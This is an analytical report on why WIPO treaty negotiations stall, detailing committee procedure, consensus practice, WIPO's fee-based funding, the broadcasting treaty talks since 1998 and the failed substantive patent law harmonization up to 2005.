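# Why Specialized UN Treaty Negotiations Stall, and What WIPO's Record Predicts for AI Rules

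## How WIPO negotiates treaties

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. It was created by a 1967 convention, is based in Geneva and, by its own count, had 193 member states in 2021. It runs the registries through which companies and inventors seek protection in many countries at once, and it hosts the committees in which governments negotiate intellectual property treaties. Here, "treaty body" means a committee of governments that negotiates treaties, although international lawyers usually use the term for the UN expert committees that monitor human rights treaties.

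WIPO's member states concluded two treaties in 2024, one on genetic resources and one on industrial designs. In the report that WIPO (2026) published for its July Assemblies, Director General Daren Tang cited both as evidence that multilateral talks still work. But member states have been discussing a treaty for broadcasters since 1998. Governments have recently begun raising questions about artificial intelligence in some of the same committees, so it matters how proposals move through them and where they can stall.

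### The committees and their parent

Most drafting happens in standing committees, which are permanent bodies of all member states. Each committee discusses one field of law and prepares treaty texts for it. The Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) covers copyright and the related rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters. Patents have their own committee, the Standing Committee on the Law of Patents (SCP). The Standing Committee on the Law of Trademarks, Industrial Designs and Geographical Indications (SCT) covers brands, the look of products, and place names used for goods such as wines and cheeses.

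Their workloads differ a good deal. The South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System*, an account of the July 2025 Assemblies by a research organisation of developing countries, describes the SCT as working on country names and on-screen interface designs. After 36 sessions, the SCP was still discussing how to arrive at a work programme and had made no progress on its five topics since its nineteenth session.

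The Intergovernmental Committee (IGC), which handles genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore, has a shorter mandate. It expires every two years unless member states renew it, as they did in July 2025 for 2026 and 2027.

A mandate defines what a committee may negotiate and the result it should work toward. Mandates come from the General Assembly, WIPO's top decision-making body, which meets each July and reviews the committees' work.

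### From a state's paper to a treaty in force

A negotiation starts with a paper, which any member state or group of states can submit to a committee. In December 2025, Indonesia proposed a binding instrument on copyright royalties in the digital economy, then submitted draft elements for it in May 2026, and the SCCR will take the matter up again at its next session, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026).

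If delegations want to go further, the chair may issue a draft, called a chair's text, on the chair's own authority. No state has agreed to it, and any state can disown it. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48*, which covers the May 2026 session, quotes both the African Group and the United States complaining that the latest broadcasting draft ignored objections they had raised repeatedly. The chair then promised to write a separate paper with options on the disputed points.

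The General Assembly can issue a mandate before a draft exists or long after discussion begins. Broadcasting joined the SCCR's agenda in 1998, and the General Assembly gave detailed instructions on it in 2006 and 2007. Copyright exceptions for libraries and schools came up in 2004 and received a mandate in 2012. Flynn, Schirru and Deady note in *WIPO General Assembly Meeting on SCCR Expresses Consensus for Progress* that these are the only SCCR subjects with a mandate to draft an international instrument. The other subjects on the agenda are formally only topics for discussion.

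When a committee thinks a text is ready, it recommends that the General Assembly convene a diplomatic conference, the final meeting at which states settle the wording and adopt the treaty. The decision to convene one is the main hurdle. For the broadcasting treaty, the 2007 instructions require agreement on its objectives, specific scope and object of protection before a conference is convened.

The conference has its own rules. The rules of one earlier WIPO conference, in the text headed *Reconsideration of Matters Decided*, call for consensus as far as possible and, failing that, a two-thirds majority for certain decisions, including the choice of its starting draft. A state that fears losing such a vote has good reason to resist earlier, in the committee, where its objection is enough to block progress.

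Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. A state takes on the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text requires, and only for the states that have joined.

A treaty is only one possible product of WIPO negotiations. A joint recommendation, which the General Assembly adopts together with the assembly of one of the older intellectual property unions, carries some political weight but is not binding. A model law is a template that national legislators can copy or adapt. A toolkit provides practical, nonbinding guidance. In May 2026, the SCCR received a finished toolkit on access to copyrighted works in the collections of libraries, archives and museums.

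The 2012 mandate on exceptions leaves open the choice among most of these options, and delegations disagree over it. Brazil, which would accept a joint recommendation, told the SCCR that toolkits do not replace what the General Assembly asked for. Agreed texts that are not binding, known as soft law, can also be hard to negotiate. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union want the SCT to adopt a joint recommendation on interface designs, while the African Group, Brazil and India first want a study of its effects on poorer economies.

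### Votes on paper, consensus in practice

Formally, WIPO could settle most of these disputes by majority vote. Under its General Rules of Procedure, last amended in July 2023 (WIPO, 2023), decisions by default require a simple majority of the votes cast. The rules cover the standing committees and the IGC by name. Abstentions do not count, a tie defeats the proposal, and half the members make a quorum. In a body of 193 states, 49 delegations could therefore carry a decision at a meeting of 97, or fewer if some abstained. A proposal needs the support of only one other delegation to go to a vote.

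A committee may delete an item from its agenda during a session, apparently by a simple majority, since the rules set no special majority for this. Adding an item mid-session is harder because it requires two thirds of the votes cast and the matter must be urgent.

In practice the committees work by consensus, which means a decision stands unless a state formally objects. Consensus doesn't require a unanimous vote, so a delegation that dislikes a decision can let it pass by staying silent. In May 2026 the SCCR was considering four documents on exceptions: one from the African Group, one from the chair and vice-chair, and two from the United States. Under the rules, the committee would by default have voted on competing proposals in the order they were submitted. Instead, the delegations asked the chair to write another document drawing on all four.

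The main reason for this habit is probably that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. If a majority outvoted the United States or the European Union on copyright, the resulting treaty would leave out some of the largest markets. The outvoted states could also take the subject to another body with more favorable members or rules, which scholars call forum shifting. Delegations have a further reason to avoid votes because those in the majority on one item may well be in the minority on the next.

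The drawback is that one group can hold up a text without a majority. The South Centre reports that the African Group said in 2025 it would not support sending the broadcasting treaty to a diplomatic conference without parallel progress on exceptions. Making progress on one subject a condition for progress on another is called linkage. The European Union, which can also hold up a text, opposes any binding instrument on exceptions.

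Consensus also makes it hard to drop items that members cannot finish negotiating. An item can be dropped only if no state objects, and the states that proposed it or are using it as a bargaining chip normally will. Even if it is dropped, any member can ask, with a month's notice, for it to go back on the next session's draft agenda.

As a result, the SCCR's 2026 report still lists broadcasting, exceptions, digital copyright and artists' resale royalties (both discussed since 2015), and the rights of theatre directors (since 2017) as agenda items. In December 2025, the committee carried forward only one of three documents on digital copyright, but it kept the topic on the agenda.

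Old agenda items then delay new ones. GRULAC, the Latin American and Caribbean group, wants digital copyright, including AI, to become a permanent agenda item of the SCCR. Several members refuse until the committee has finished one of the two older subjects. Brazil told the May 2026 session that its agenda looked "unfit for the current times". Two months later, the General Assembly directed the committee to continue work on all ongoing issues, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es* (2026). ("L&Es" are limitations and exceptions, the rules that allow some uses of protected works without the owner's permission.) The Assembly had made the same decision in 2025.

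### Groups, observers and closed rooms

Delegations do much of their talking through regional groups, though China speaks on its own. The groups are the African Group, GRULAC, the Asia and Pacific Group, the Central European and Baltic States, and Group B, which is made up of developed countries, including the United States, Japan and western European states. The European Union also speaks as a bloc. At the July 2025 Assemblies, Denmark delivered the EU's opening statement, which the Council of the European Union (2025) had circulated.

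Countries in the same group can disagree. Group B as a whole calls for progress on the broadcasting treaty, for example, but the United States is one of the strongest opponents of the broad version that the European Union favours.

About 250 organisations also attend as observers. To qualify, a non-governmental organisation must work mainly on intellectual property and have a headquarters, democratically adopted statutes and the authority to speak for its members. The WIPO Assemblies grant permanent observer status, and a committee can admit ad hoc observers to its own sessions.

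States sometimes reject applications for observer status. In 2013 they turned down two applicants, including Pirate Parties International, the federation of parties that campaign for looser copyright, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Approves 15 New Observers Including DNDi, COHRED; Pirate Party Rejected* (2013). The observers include both industry and public-interest bodies. WIPO's 2025 list, *International Non-Governmental Organizations Admitted as Observers to the Meetings of the Assemblies*, includes the African broadcasters' union and the African library associations. The ten ad hoc observers that the SCCR admitted in December 2025 included songwriters' bodies and collecting societies but no library or user group.

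Observers may speak when the chair invites them, but they cannot vote or submit proposals or amendments, so their influence on a text depends on persuading a delegation to propose their wording. Delegations and observers read out their positions in plenary sessions, but member states bargain in informal meetings without observers in the room. In May 2026, observers could not even listen to those meetings.

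The public record therefore holds the opening statements and the chair's summary, with little in between, and outside accounts tend to follow the interests of whoever wrote them. The Centre on Knowledge Governance, which favours broader exceptions, called the five-day session in May 2026 a breakthrough, as did Hackett (2026) in *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO*, written for the library organisation EIFL. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 at WIPO* described states that were willing to talk but still agreed on little, and Third World Network (2026), in *WIPO*, found the same session's broadcasting talks deadlocked.

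### Who pays

WIPO depends very little on its members' money. Its performance report for 2024/25 (WIPO, 2026) put total income for the two years at 976.4 million Swiss francs, 95% of it from registration fees. The largest source by far is the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an inventor file one international application instead of starting separately in each country. The Madrid System works similarly for trademarks, and the Hague System for designs. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* projects a similar pattern.

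| Income, million Swiss francs | 2024/25, actual | 2026/27, budget |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications (PCT) | 742.4 | 717.7 |
| Trademarks (Madrid) | 169.9 | 168.3 |
| Designs (Hague) | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| Member states' contributions | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| Other | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Total | 976.4 | 945.0 |

WIPO's secretariat depends on income from services to patent and trademark owners, and Tang's foreword to the budget describes WIPO as unique among UN agencies in serving the private sector directly. This may well influence the advice and papers the staff produce. The South Centre objects, for example, that a plan the secretariat drafted for the SCCR focused on toolkits and did not propose work on binding instruments. The figures do not show, however, that industry gets the treaties it wants because it pays for WIPO.

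But the applicants who pay WIPO's fees are buying a service and have no vote. Member states approve the budget. In July 2025 they passed it only after agreeing to rename a new development fund, and they asked the secretariat to draw up criteria for the projects the fund would pay for. The applicants are also not a single Western bloc. Chinese applicants filed 73,718 of the 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, according to *Property organization releases annual data, China's international patent applications continue to lead* (2026).

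The patent committee is among the most stuck despite the fees patents bring WIPO, which suggests that fee income does not lead to treaties. Copyright needs no registration and brings WIPO no such fees, yet publishers and broadcasters follow the SCCR closely. They can influence it only through observers and national delegations.

WIPO spent 23.8 million of its 778.4 million francs in 2024/25 on developing international norms, about 3%. WIPO's registries earn money whether or not a committee finishes a treaty, so a deadlock does little financial harm to the organisation or its members.

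### Measuring a stall

Whether a negotiation has stalled or is just slow is partly subjective, so this section counts the years an item has spent on the agenda without a decision to convene a diplomatic conference or drop the item. As of December 2026, the count is 28 years for the broadcasting treaty. For exceptions, it is 22 years if we count from 2004, as WIPO's report does, or 21 if we count from the committee's approval of a work plan on the subject, as the Centre on Knowledge Governance does.

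The count is crude. It does not reflect improvements in a draft, and it can stop without a treaty being adopted, because a diplomatic conference can fail. A mandate renewal, such as the IGC gets every two years, does not stop the count, because states have only agreed to keep talking.

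## The broadcasting treaty, unfinished since 1998

Broadcasters want a treaty that would let them act in other countries against people who take their signals without permission. The SCCR has discussed one at every session since 1998, according to WIPO, and in 2007 it held two special sessions on nothing else. The latest draft, which WIPO (2026) published in March, has 17 articles. The chair and his fellow drafters state in the introductory note that members have not agreed on any of the draft's contents.

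### Signals and programmes

A signal is the electronic carrier of a programme, and the law treats the two separately. When a station buys the right to show a film or a football match, the copyright usually stays with the studio or the league. If a website streams the station's channel to its own viewers, the station loses audience but may have no right of its own to sue on, leaving it dependent on the copyright owner to act.

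Older treaties protect broadcasters only in part. The Rome Convention of 1961 gives them rights over rebroadcasting and recording, but it covers only wireless transmission. A 1974 convention covers signals sent by satellite. In 1996 WIPO members concluded two treaties for the internet age, which covered authors, performers and record producers but not broadcasters.

Some developing countries also want a new treaty. The Philippines warned in December 2025 that the delay leaves broadcasters exposed, particularly in developing economies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH presses WIPO to finalize long-delayed Broadcasting Treaty* (2026). Pakistan reaffirmed its support for a treaty at the same session, according to statements published by WIPO.

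Most of the governments that oppose the current draft would accept a rule against live piracy. They object to broader rights because a school, library or film producer might then need a broadcaster's permission to use a programme the broadcaster did not make.

### What the draft would mean for a school

Suppose a television station airs a film whose copyright has expired, and a school records the broadcast to show in class the following week.

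The United States wants the treaty to contain a single right, over "simultaneous retransmissions to the public" of a station's scheduled broadcasts. The station could then stop a website from streaming the channel while the film was on, and stop the school from relaying the broadcast live to the public on its own website. The treaty would not affect the school's recording.

Article 6 of the draft contains this right over live retransmission. Article 7 adds an exclusive right to authorise recording, which the draft calls "fixation". The school would therefore need the station's permission to record the film from the broadcast, even though nobody owns the copyright in it, because Article 3(5) protects the signal whether or not the programme is in copyright. The school could still copy the film from an archive or a disc, since the station would gain no rights in the film itself.

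Article 8 lets a station prohibit others from relaying or recording streams of its stored programmes, such as those on its catch-up service. The protection lasts for a "reasonably short period" before or after the scheduled broadcast, and each country decides how long that is. A school that missed the film and recorded it from the catch-up service the next day would need permission.

The table shows what the treaty would require in a country that had made no exception for schools.

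| What someone does with the film | Live retransmission right only | With Article 7 | With Articles 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website streams the broadcast as it airs | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| The school records the broadcast | Free | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| The school records it from catch-up the next day | Free | Free | Permission needed |
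| The school plays its recording in class | Free | Free | Free |
| The school copies the film from an archive | Free | Free | Free |

National law would determine whether a school needs a licence to record a broadcast. Article 11 allows each country to make exceptions for teaching, research, private use, quotation, news excerpts and archives, but does not oblige any country to do so. Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes the draft, told the General Assembly in July 2026 that Article 7 would require educators to license a broadcast merely to record it. That is true only where a country makes no exception, but the group is right that the treaty would not guarantee one.

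Countries also have some choice over the rights themselves. Under Article 10, a country can notify WIPO that it will not apply Articles 6 to 9, or will apply them only in part, if it protects broadcasters adequately by other means, such as unfair competition law, telecommunications rules and criminal penalties. Its law must still provide effective ways to prevent the unauthorised uses those articles cover. Read literally, that requirement could extend to the school's recording, so Article 10 may offer less freedom than it seems to.

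The best argument for Article 7 is that a right over simultaneous retransmission would not cover a website that recorded a match and posted it an hour later. The drafters argue in their notes that recording may be the most relevant step in exploiting a signal, and they define fixation to include uploading a broadcast directly to an on-demand site. But if one person makes the recording and another posts it, the station has no treaty right against the second person. The drafters suggest that the station might ask a court to order that person to reveal who made the recording.

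Opponents answer that copyright already covers most of what pirates take. Knowledge Ecology International (2026), a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, notes that supporters of the draft have not named a country where broadcasts of sporting events are in the public domain. It attributes some piracy to expensive subscriptions and blocking by country. The copyright argument is weaker where copyright owners are slow to sue, or where a station lacks their permission to sue for them.

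### Webcasting and the failure of 2007

WIPO held a symposium on broadcasters' rights in Manila in 1997, and the SCCR took up the subject at its first session the following year. Governments submitted proposals over the next several years, and by 2004 the chair had merged them into a single text. Delegations then had to decide whether to include webcasters, the companies that send programmes only over the internet.

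The United States wanted webcasters covered, but few other governments did. In 2004 the committee asked the chair to put webcasting in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. A 2006 draft moved webcasting to an optional appendix, and the committee then separated it from the talks on traditional broadcasting.

Later in 2006 the committee recommended a diplomatic conference, from 11 July to 1 August 2007, on a treaty limited to broadcasters and cable operators "in the traditional sense". The General Assembly made the conference conditional on agreement on the treaty's objectives, specific scope and object of protection, a condition that still applies. It gave delegations two special sessions, in January and June 2007, to reach that agreement using a "signal-based approach".

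In June 2007, delegations to the special sessions concluded that they could not reach the required agreement, and the conference did not take place. The General Assembly kept the requirement, as Infojustice notes, but set no new date for the conference.

The decision did not explain what "signal-based" meant. Everyone accepts that the treaty should protect the signal and not the programme. But a recording captures both, and states have never agreed on which of the two it should count as. According to WIPO's record of a 2014 session, some delegations supported rights over transmissions made from recordings, while others strongly questioned any rights over what happens after a recording is made. The dispute in 2026 is much the same.

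The committee has since missed other target dates. In 2012 it aimed for a text that would allow a decision on convening a conference in 2014, and in 2015 it could not agree on any recommendation to the General Assembly. In 2019 it invited the Assembly to aim for a conference in 2020 or 2021 if members agreed on the fundamental issues, but they did not agree.

### The redrafts since 2022

WIPO (2022) published a new draft in March 2022, and the chair has revised it regularly since. The introductory note to the current text lists seven versions. Third World Network refers to eight revisions, perhaps because it counts a second 2022 version that the drafters mention only in their notes.

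The March 2022 text excluded webcasters (organisations that transmit only over computer networks). The drafters then removed the exclusion because they thought it would leave too many online broadcasts unprotected. In 2024 some governments said they could not yet protect webcasters, so the drafters added Article 3(6), which lets a country exclude them by notifying WIPO.

The rights over recordings and stored programmes changed less. In 2023 and 2024 the chair's summaries recorded a common understanding that the treaty should be "narrowly focused on signal piracy" and should not extend to "post-fixation activities", meaning what people do with a recording after making it. But Articles 7 and 8 stayed in the draft. *Is the draft Broadcast Treaty consistent with the General Assembly mandate?*, an analysis of the text prepared for December 2025, found that the main provisions were no different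 from those in earlier drafts.

The current text looks more settled than it is because the drafters deliberately kept alternative wordings to a minimum. Knowledge Ecology International complained in July 2026 that the draft contained no brackets. A delegate who had not read the introductory note could easily mistake the lack of brackets for agreement.

### Sorting the articles

In informal meetings in December 2025, delegations sorted the draft treaty's articles by how close each was to agreement, and WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025) lists the result.

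| Delegations' view, December 2025 | Articles |
|---|---|
| No concerns about the wording | 1, 9, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17 |
| Support in principle, with technical changes needed | 3, 4, 6, 10 |
| Further in-depth discussion needed, above all on these | 2, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15 |

Several of the articles in the first row, such as those on technical locks and on electronic information that identifies a broadcaster, closely follow earlier WIPO treaties. They are little evidence of whether states can agree on new rights, so the table does not show that the treaty is almost two-thirds finished. Article 9 is a better sign because it protects the signals that carry material to a station before it goes on air, which the chair still listed as an open question in 2023.

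Five months later, some of the progress had been lost. WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026), on the May session, lists three areas that block a conference: Articles 7 and 8 and their connection with the exceptions in Article 11; Article 10 and its connection with Article 5, on how a country treats foreign broadcasters; and Article 3(6), on organisations that transmit only online. Articles 3 and 10 both had support in principle in December.

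Articles 5 and 10 raise a problem of fairness between countries. Normally a country would have to give foreign broadcasters the same treaty rights as its own. If one country grants full exclusive rights and another uses Article 10 to rely on telecommunications law, the second country's broadcasters would get more protection abroad than foreign broadcasters get there. The draft therefore lets a country limit foreign broadcasters to the protection their own governments offer in return. This makes it easier for states to join, but broadcasters would have to check their protection country by country.

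India wants the treaty to protect only broadcasters that have permission to transmit the programmes they carry, but the draft has no such condition. According to the drafters' explanatory notes, courts may apply the general principle that nobody should benefit from their own wrongdoing. Delegations discussed the status of these notes, and the committee stressed in May that they only explain the treaty text. India therefore cannot rely on them for a rule that the text lacks.

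The chair had promised an options paper on these three areas for the session of 30 November to 4 December 2026. Neither WIPO nor the groups that usually report on the committee appear to have published the outcome by 5 December, so it is not yet clear whether the paper narrowed the gap.

### Positions in May 2026

Third World Network, which opposes the wider text, has published the fullest account of the positions governments took in May. WIPO's summary confirms the group's list of contested articles but does not include which governments took which side.

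The United States called for deleting Articles 7 and 8, leaving the right over live retransmission. In July it told the General Assembly that the additional rights would interfere with those of film and television producers and disrupt long-standing industry contracts. Canada instead urged the committee to work on what states could agree on and set aside the rest, and said the articles on recordings could not achieve consensus.

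The United Kingdom supported rights that went beyond live retransmission to cover making programmes available online, including through catch-up services and other on-demand television. According to Third World Network, the European Union was on the same side. The EU told the General Assembly in July 2025 that it wanted a treaty that addressed "the technological realities of the 21st century" and offered to continue work on the text.

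Japan's position is less clear. Third World Network describes Japan and the EU as longstanding champions of broad rights, and in 2013 Japan proposed protecting signals sent over computer networks. In May 2026, however, Japan asked for the treaty to have top priority and for flexibility toward different national circumstances, without taking a position on the disputed articles.

The African Group wanted the treaty to cover only signal theft from traditional broadcasters. It opposed Article 8, questioned Article 7 and asked for the exceptions in Article 11 to be mandatory. It also wanted to reverse Article 3(6), so that organisations that transmit only online would be covered only in countries that chose to include them. It was concerned that online platforms that occasionally stream live sport could otherwise qualify as broadcasters.

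In December, according to *WIPO SCCR 47 Ends with Some Progress After Another Late Night*, the group had asked the more practical question of whether, under Articles 7 and 8, only companies licensed by broadcasters could sell devices for recording television. The draft does not regulate device sales, but its right over recording makes the question reasonable.

The African Group also continued to insist that a binding instrument on copyright exceptions be finished together with the broadcasting treaty. The International Publishers Association, whose members have little sympathy for new exceptions, describes the demand the same way, so there is no reason to suspect that advocates exaggerated it.

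### Who lobbied, and when

Japan's commercial broadcasters sent the SCCR a submission as early as 1999. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of mostly public broadcasters, has long supported a treaty, as have broadcasters' unions in other regions. In 2009 and 2010 the committee received a three-part study on the unauthorised use of signals and the likely effects of a treaty. The study kept piracy at the centre of the discussion but did not settle which rights would be needed to deal with it.

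From about 2006, US technology firms, libraries and civil society groups campaigned against the draft. The firms had commercial reasons, because a new right over recording could affect the equipment and services they sold. In 2006 the committee also separated webcasting from the main talks, so internet companies could no longer expect to gain rights as webcasters. This may have made it easier for some of them to oppose the draft, though that is a guess.

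Libraries and civil society groups were still objecting in 2026. In May, the library organisation EIFL asked for changes to Articles 7, 8 and 11. The Library Copyright Alliance, another observer, said the disagreement over those three articles was so fundamental that it saw no way to a conference unless members resolved it. Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, warned that broadcasters could gain exclusive rights over material that belongs to everyone. Knowledge Ecology International argued in *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), a statement delivered on 10 July, that broadcasters could have had a treaty long ago if they had given up rights over content.

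It is hard to tell how much this lobbying influenced governments. The US position suits technology firms, libraries and Hollywood studios, although they usually want different things from copyright law. The broadcasters' influence is easier to see in the draft treaty. Articles 7 and 8 remain in it despite repeated requests to remove them, but support from the EU and the United Kingdom may explain that without any lobbying.

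### Why the talks have not finished

In July 2026 Sylvie Forbin, the deputy director general responsible for copyright, gave her last report to the General Assembly before retiring. She said the committee was in a "paradoxical situation", spending about two-thirds of its time on two old subjects while members pressed it to take up digital questions. After more than 27 years without a result on broadcasting, she said, it was "time to take stock". Brazil had gone further in May, proposing that if the committee again failed to agree on a conference, it should drop the treaty and give the time to digital copyright and AI.

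Iran told the May session that drafts going beyond the Assembly's mandate were one of the main reasons for the lack of progress. The United States and the African Group also complained that the text exceeded the mandate. They have a good case on Article 8, because the drafters concede in their notes that a catch-up stream is a signal sent to one viewer on request, not a broadcast to the general public. Their case on Article 7 is weaker, because the school in the example would be capturing a live signal, and the article would not govern what the school did with the recording afterwards.

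The mandate is not a good explanation of the stall, however. The talks were already in difficulty before the Assembly adopted it, and the Assembly could change it if members agreed on what they wanted. The critics also disagree about what it requires. Article 3(5) protects the signal even when the film is in the public domain. Iran considers this rule faithful to the mandate and wants to keep it, while public-domain campaigners are very uneasy about it. If all the rich countries wanted only a right over live retransmission, the chair could delete Articles 7 and 8, and the argument about the mandate would largely disappear.

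The split between the United States and Europe explains more of the delay. European countries in the Rome Convention already recognise a broadcaster's right over recording, and the drafters cite a 2001 EU directive that lets broadcasters control the online posting of recordings of their broadcasts. For European countries, Article 7 would extend a familiar rule to more countries. The United States never joined the Rome Convention, so the article would introduce a kind of right that the country has not accepted internationally.

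Article 10 would let the United States leave Article 7 out of its own law, but the United States still objects, probably because foreign stations show American films and series. Those stations would gain the new rights wherever other countries applied Article 7, and an opt-out at home would not protect American producers abroad. This makes the disagreement hard to settle by adding flexibility, as the drafters have mostly tried to do since 2022.

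The transatlantic split is only a partial explanation. In the early 2000s the main dispute was over webcasting, and the United States then favored wider coverage. But in both periods rich countries have disagreed about how far the rights should extend, and that disagreement would probably prevent a conference today even if every developing country dropped its objections.

Linkage to exceptions cannot explain the early failures, because the committee failed to hold its planned 2007 conference five years before the General Assembly gave it a mandate on exceptions. But linkage is now a separate obstacle. A treaty with one right over live retransmission would meet the United States' main demand and many of the African Group's objections to the text. The African Group would still want an exceptions instrument to go with it, and the United States and the EU both reject a binding one.

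The African Group sounded more flexible in July 2026, when it promised to "engage constructively" on the broadcasting text, but it did not withdraw its condition. In the same debate, it asked the Assembly to help start negotiations on the text of an exceptions instrument. The EU has asked for the broadcasting treaty more insistently than the United States has, so it has more reason to offer something on exceptions. So far it has offered capacity building and possible nonbinding instruments.

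## The failed attempt to harmonize patent law

WIPO's patent committee, the SCP, put its draft treaty on hold in 2006 and has not negotiated a treaty text since, whereas the broadcasting talks have a draft. In 2000, WIPO members adopted a patent treaty that the committee had helped write, but that treaty dealt with a different kind of rule.

### Paperwork and patentability

Patent formalities are the rules for applying, such as which documents an inventor must file, in what language, and what happens after a missed deadline. Substantive patent law determines which inventions qualify for a patent.

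The dispute at WIPO centered on four substantive terms. Prior art is everything already public that an examiner may compare with an application. An invention has novelty if the prior art does not already contain it, and an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person. A grace period is a time before filing, usually six or twelve months, when inventors can disclose their own inventions without the disclosure counting as prior art.

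An engineer who describes a new pump at a conference in March and applies for patents in September can still get one in the United States, which has a twelve-month grace period. She cannot get one in Europe, because the European Patent Convention has almost no grace period and her own talk means the pump is no longer new. Common paperwork would make both applications cheaper but would not change either outcome.

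Governments first tried to harmonize substantive patent law, the harder subject. In 1983 WIPO's Director General proposed a study of the grace period, which grew into a draft treaty, but a diplomatic conference in 1991 ended without adopting it. The law-journal article *Patent Law Treaty* says the United States left the discussions in January 1994 for lack of support at home. The following year members turned to formalities, and after eight preparatory sessions and a conference, they adopted the Patent Law Treaty on 1 June 2000. The article argues that the negotiators left ambiguities even in that text. They could probably finish it because uniform paperwork places few limits on any government's policy.

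### From the Paris Convention to TRIPS

Many developing countries were wary of substantive talks because the previous round had not produced the changes they wanted. The Paris Convention of 1883, which WIPO administers, requires countries to treat foreign patent applicants like their own but lets them decide what can be patented. In the 1970s developing countries asked to revise it to give them more power to license a patent to local manufacturers when its owner did not produce in the country. A diplomatic conference met in four sessions between 1980 and 1984 but could not agree on a revision.

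The United States, with support from Japan and European governments, then brought patents into the trade negotiations that began in 1986. US companies, including Pfizer and IBM, lobbied for the move. The resulting 1994 TRIPS agreement obliges members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to offer patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for twenty years from filing.

The move from WIPO to the trade talks is the classic case of forum shifting. At WIPO, a developing country could turn down a patent treaty with few consequences. In the trade talks, patents came in a package with access to rich countries' markets, and a government that refused TRIPS had to stay out of the WTO. A WTO member that wins a dispute can also retaliate with trade sanctions, which WIPO's treaties do not allow. The resentment lasted. In 2010 an official from a developing country said TRIPS "was rammed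 down our throats", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Returns To Substantive Patent Law Talks After 5 Years With Balance* (2010).

TRIPS requires patents for inventions that are new and involve an inventive step but does not define either term. WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* lists both among the issues the agreement left unresolved. Governments call the freedom such gaps leave them "policy space" or "flexibilities". WTO ministers encouraged countries to use it in the 2001 Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. India used it in March 2005, when its parliament barred patents on new forms of known substances unless they work better than the old ones.

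### Sixteen articles or four topics

In November 2000 the SCP decided to work toward a Substantive Patent Law Treaty, and in May 2001 it discussed a first draft. It planned to start with matters directly relevant to granting patents, such as prior art, novelty, inventive step and how fully an applicant must describe the invention. WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty*, a short official history, records agreement in principle on a few points, including the treaty's scope. But the text grew from session to session. Its provisions on which subjects countries must patent, and on the grounds for refusing a patent, worried governments that wanted to keep the freedom they had under TRIPS.

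Developing countries proposed their own amendments, which included general exceptions, protection for public health, and rules on technology transfer and on anticompetitive conduct by patent owners. They also asked for a disclosure requirement for inventions that use genetic resources or traditional knowledge. Colombia had raised that idea in 1999, and it led to the creation of the IGC.

By 2004 the draft had 16 articles, 16 rules and 180 paragraphs of guidelines, and the SCP discussed all of it at every session. In May the United States, Japan and the European Patent Office proposed keeping only prior art, the grace period, novelty and inventive step, and deferring the rest. The SCP could not agree, so the three took the idea to the General Assembly. The *Proposal by the United States of America, Japan and the European Patent Office* (2004) argued that common standards would improve patents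 and spare offices from repeating each other's work, and that these four topics offered the best chance of early agreement.

The sponsors had agreed on which topics to negotiate, but not yet on the terms. A footnote to their proposal made the grace period "subject to movement on first-to-invent". The United States then gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, whereas nearly every other country gave it to the first to file. In effect, the other sponsors would discuss the grace period, which the Americans wanted, only if the United States compromised on its rule.

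The Assembly reached no consensus on the plan in autumn 2004 and left the Director General, Kamil Idris, to set the date of the SCP's next session after informal consultations.

### Casablanca

Idris held invitation-only consultations in Casablanca on 16 February 2005. Fifteen states and five regional organizations attended, and R.A. Mashelkar, an Indian government scientist, chaired. Participants went beyond choosing a date and recommended fast-track work on six subjects, four in the SCP and two in the IGC, according to WIPO's *Future Work Program for the Standing Committee on the Law of Patents* (2005). Brazil's delegate refused to endorse the resulting statement.

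Fourteen developing countries, which called themselves the Friends of Development and had proposed a "Development Agenda" for WIPO the year before, objected to the plan. The main disagreement was over which subjects would go into the same treaty.

| Subject | Casablanca plan | Friends of Development |
|---|---|---|
| Prior art, grace period, novelty, inventive step | SCP, fast track | One SCP treaty |
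| Genetic resources, how fully to describe an invention | IGC, fast track | The same SCP treaty |
| Technology transfer, anticompetitive practices, public-interest safeguards | Not on the fast track | The same SCP treaty |

India rejected the plan in April, as Intellectual Property Watch's *India Joins Opposition To Casablanca Patent Meeting Outcome* (2005) reported, although an Indian had chaired the meeting. Chile, which had also attended, said in June that it could not accept the plan either.

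The SCP debated the plan on 1 and 2 June 2005, with 85 states present. WIPO's *Draft Report* (2005) of the session records the arguments. The United States said that discussing the whole draft was "unmanageable, inefficient and unworkable", and that a shorter list would help small inventors who struggle with differences between national laws. The United Kingdom added that a clear definition of prior art would protect the public domain, and that a strict novelty rule would reserve patents for real additions to knowledge. It also suggested reconnecting the subjects later at a single diplomatic conference, which would consider the results of all the committees together.

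Argentina, speaking for the Friends of Development, answered that the four topics were the core conditions for getting a patent, and that fixing them by treaty would take away freedom that countries still had under TRIPS. Developing countries had not asked for these negotiations. South Africa also objected to splitting the work, because the SCP's track would clearly lead to a treaty but nobody knew what the IGC's would produce. Chile pointed out that the IGC's mandate was about to expire and that many governments could not afford to send experts to both committees.

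Developing countries reasonably feared losing policy space, though the risk depended on how strict a treaty's standards were. A demanding common test for inventive step would have kept weak patents out of poor and rich countries alike. But developing countries had no assurance of getting one, and any binding test might have called into question a law like the one India had just passed. South Africa's objection about the tracks was harder to answer. The British offer of a joint conference was the only real attempt to do so, and it relied on trust that the Casablanca meeting had already damaged.

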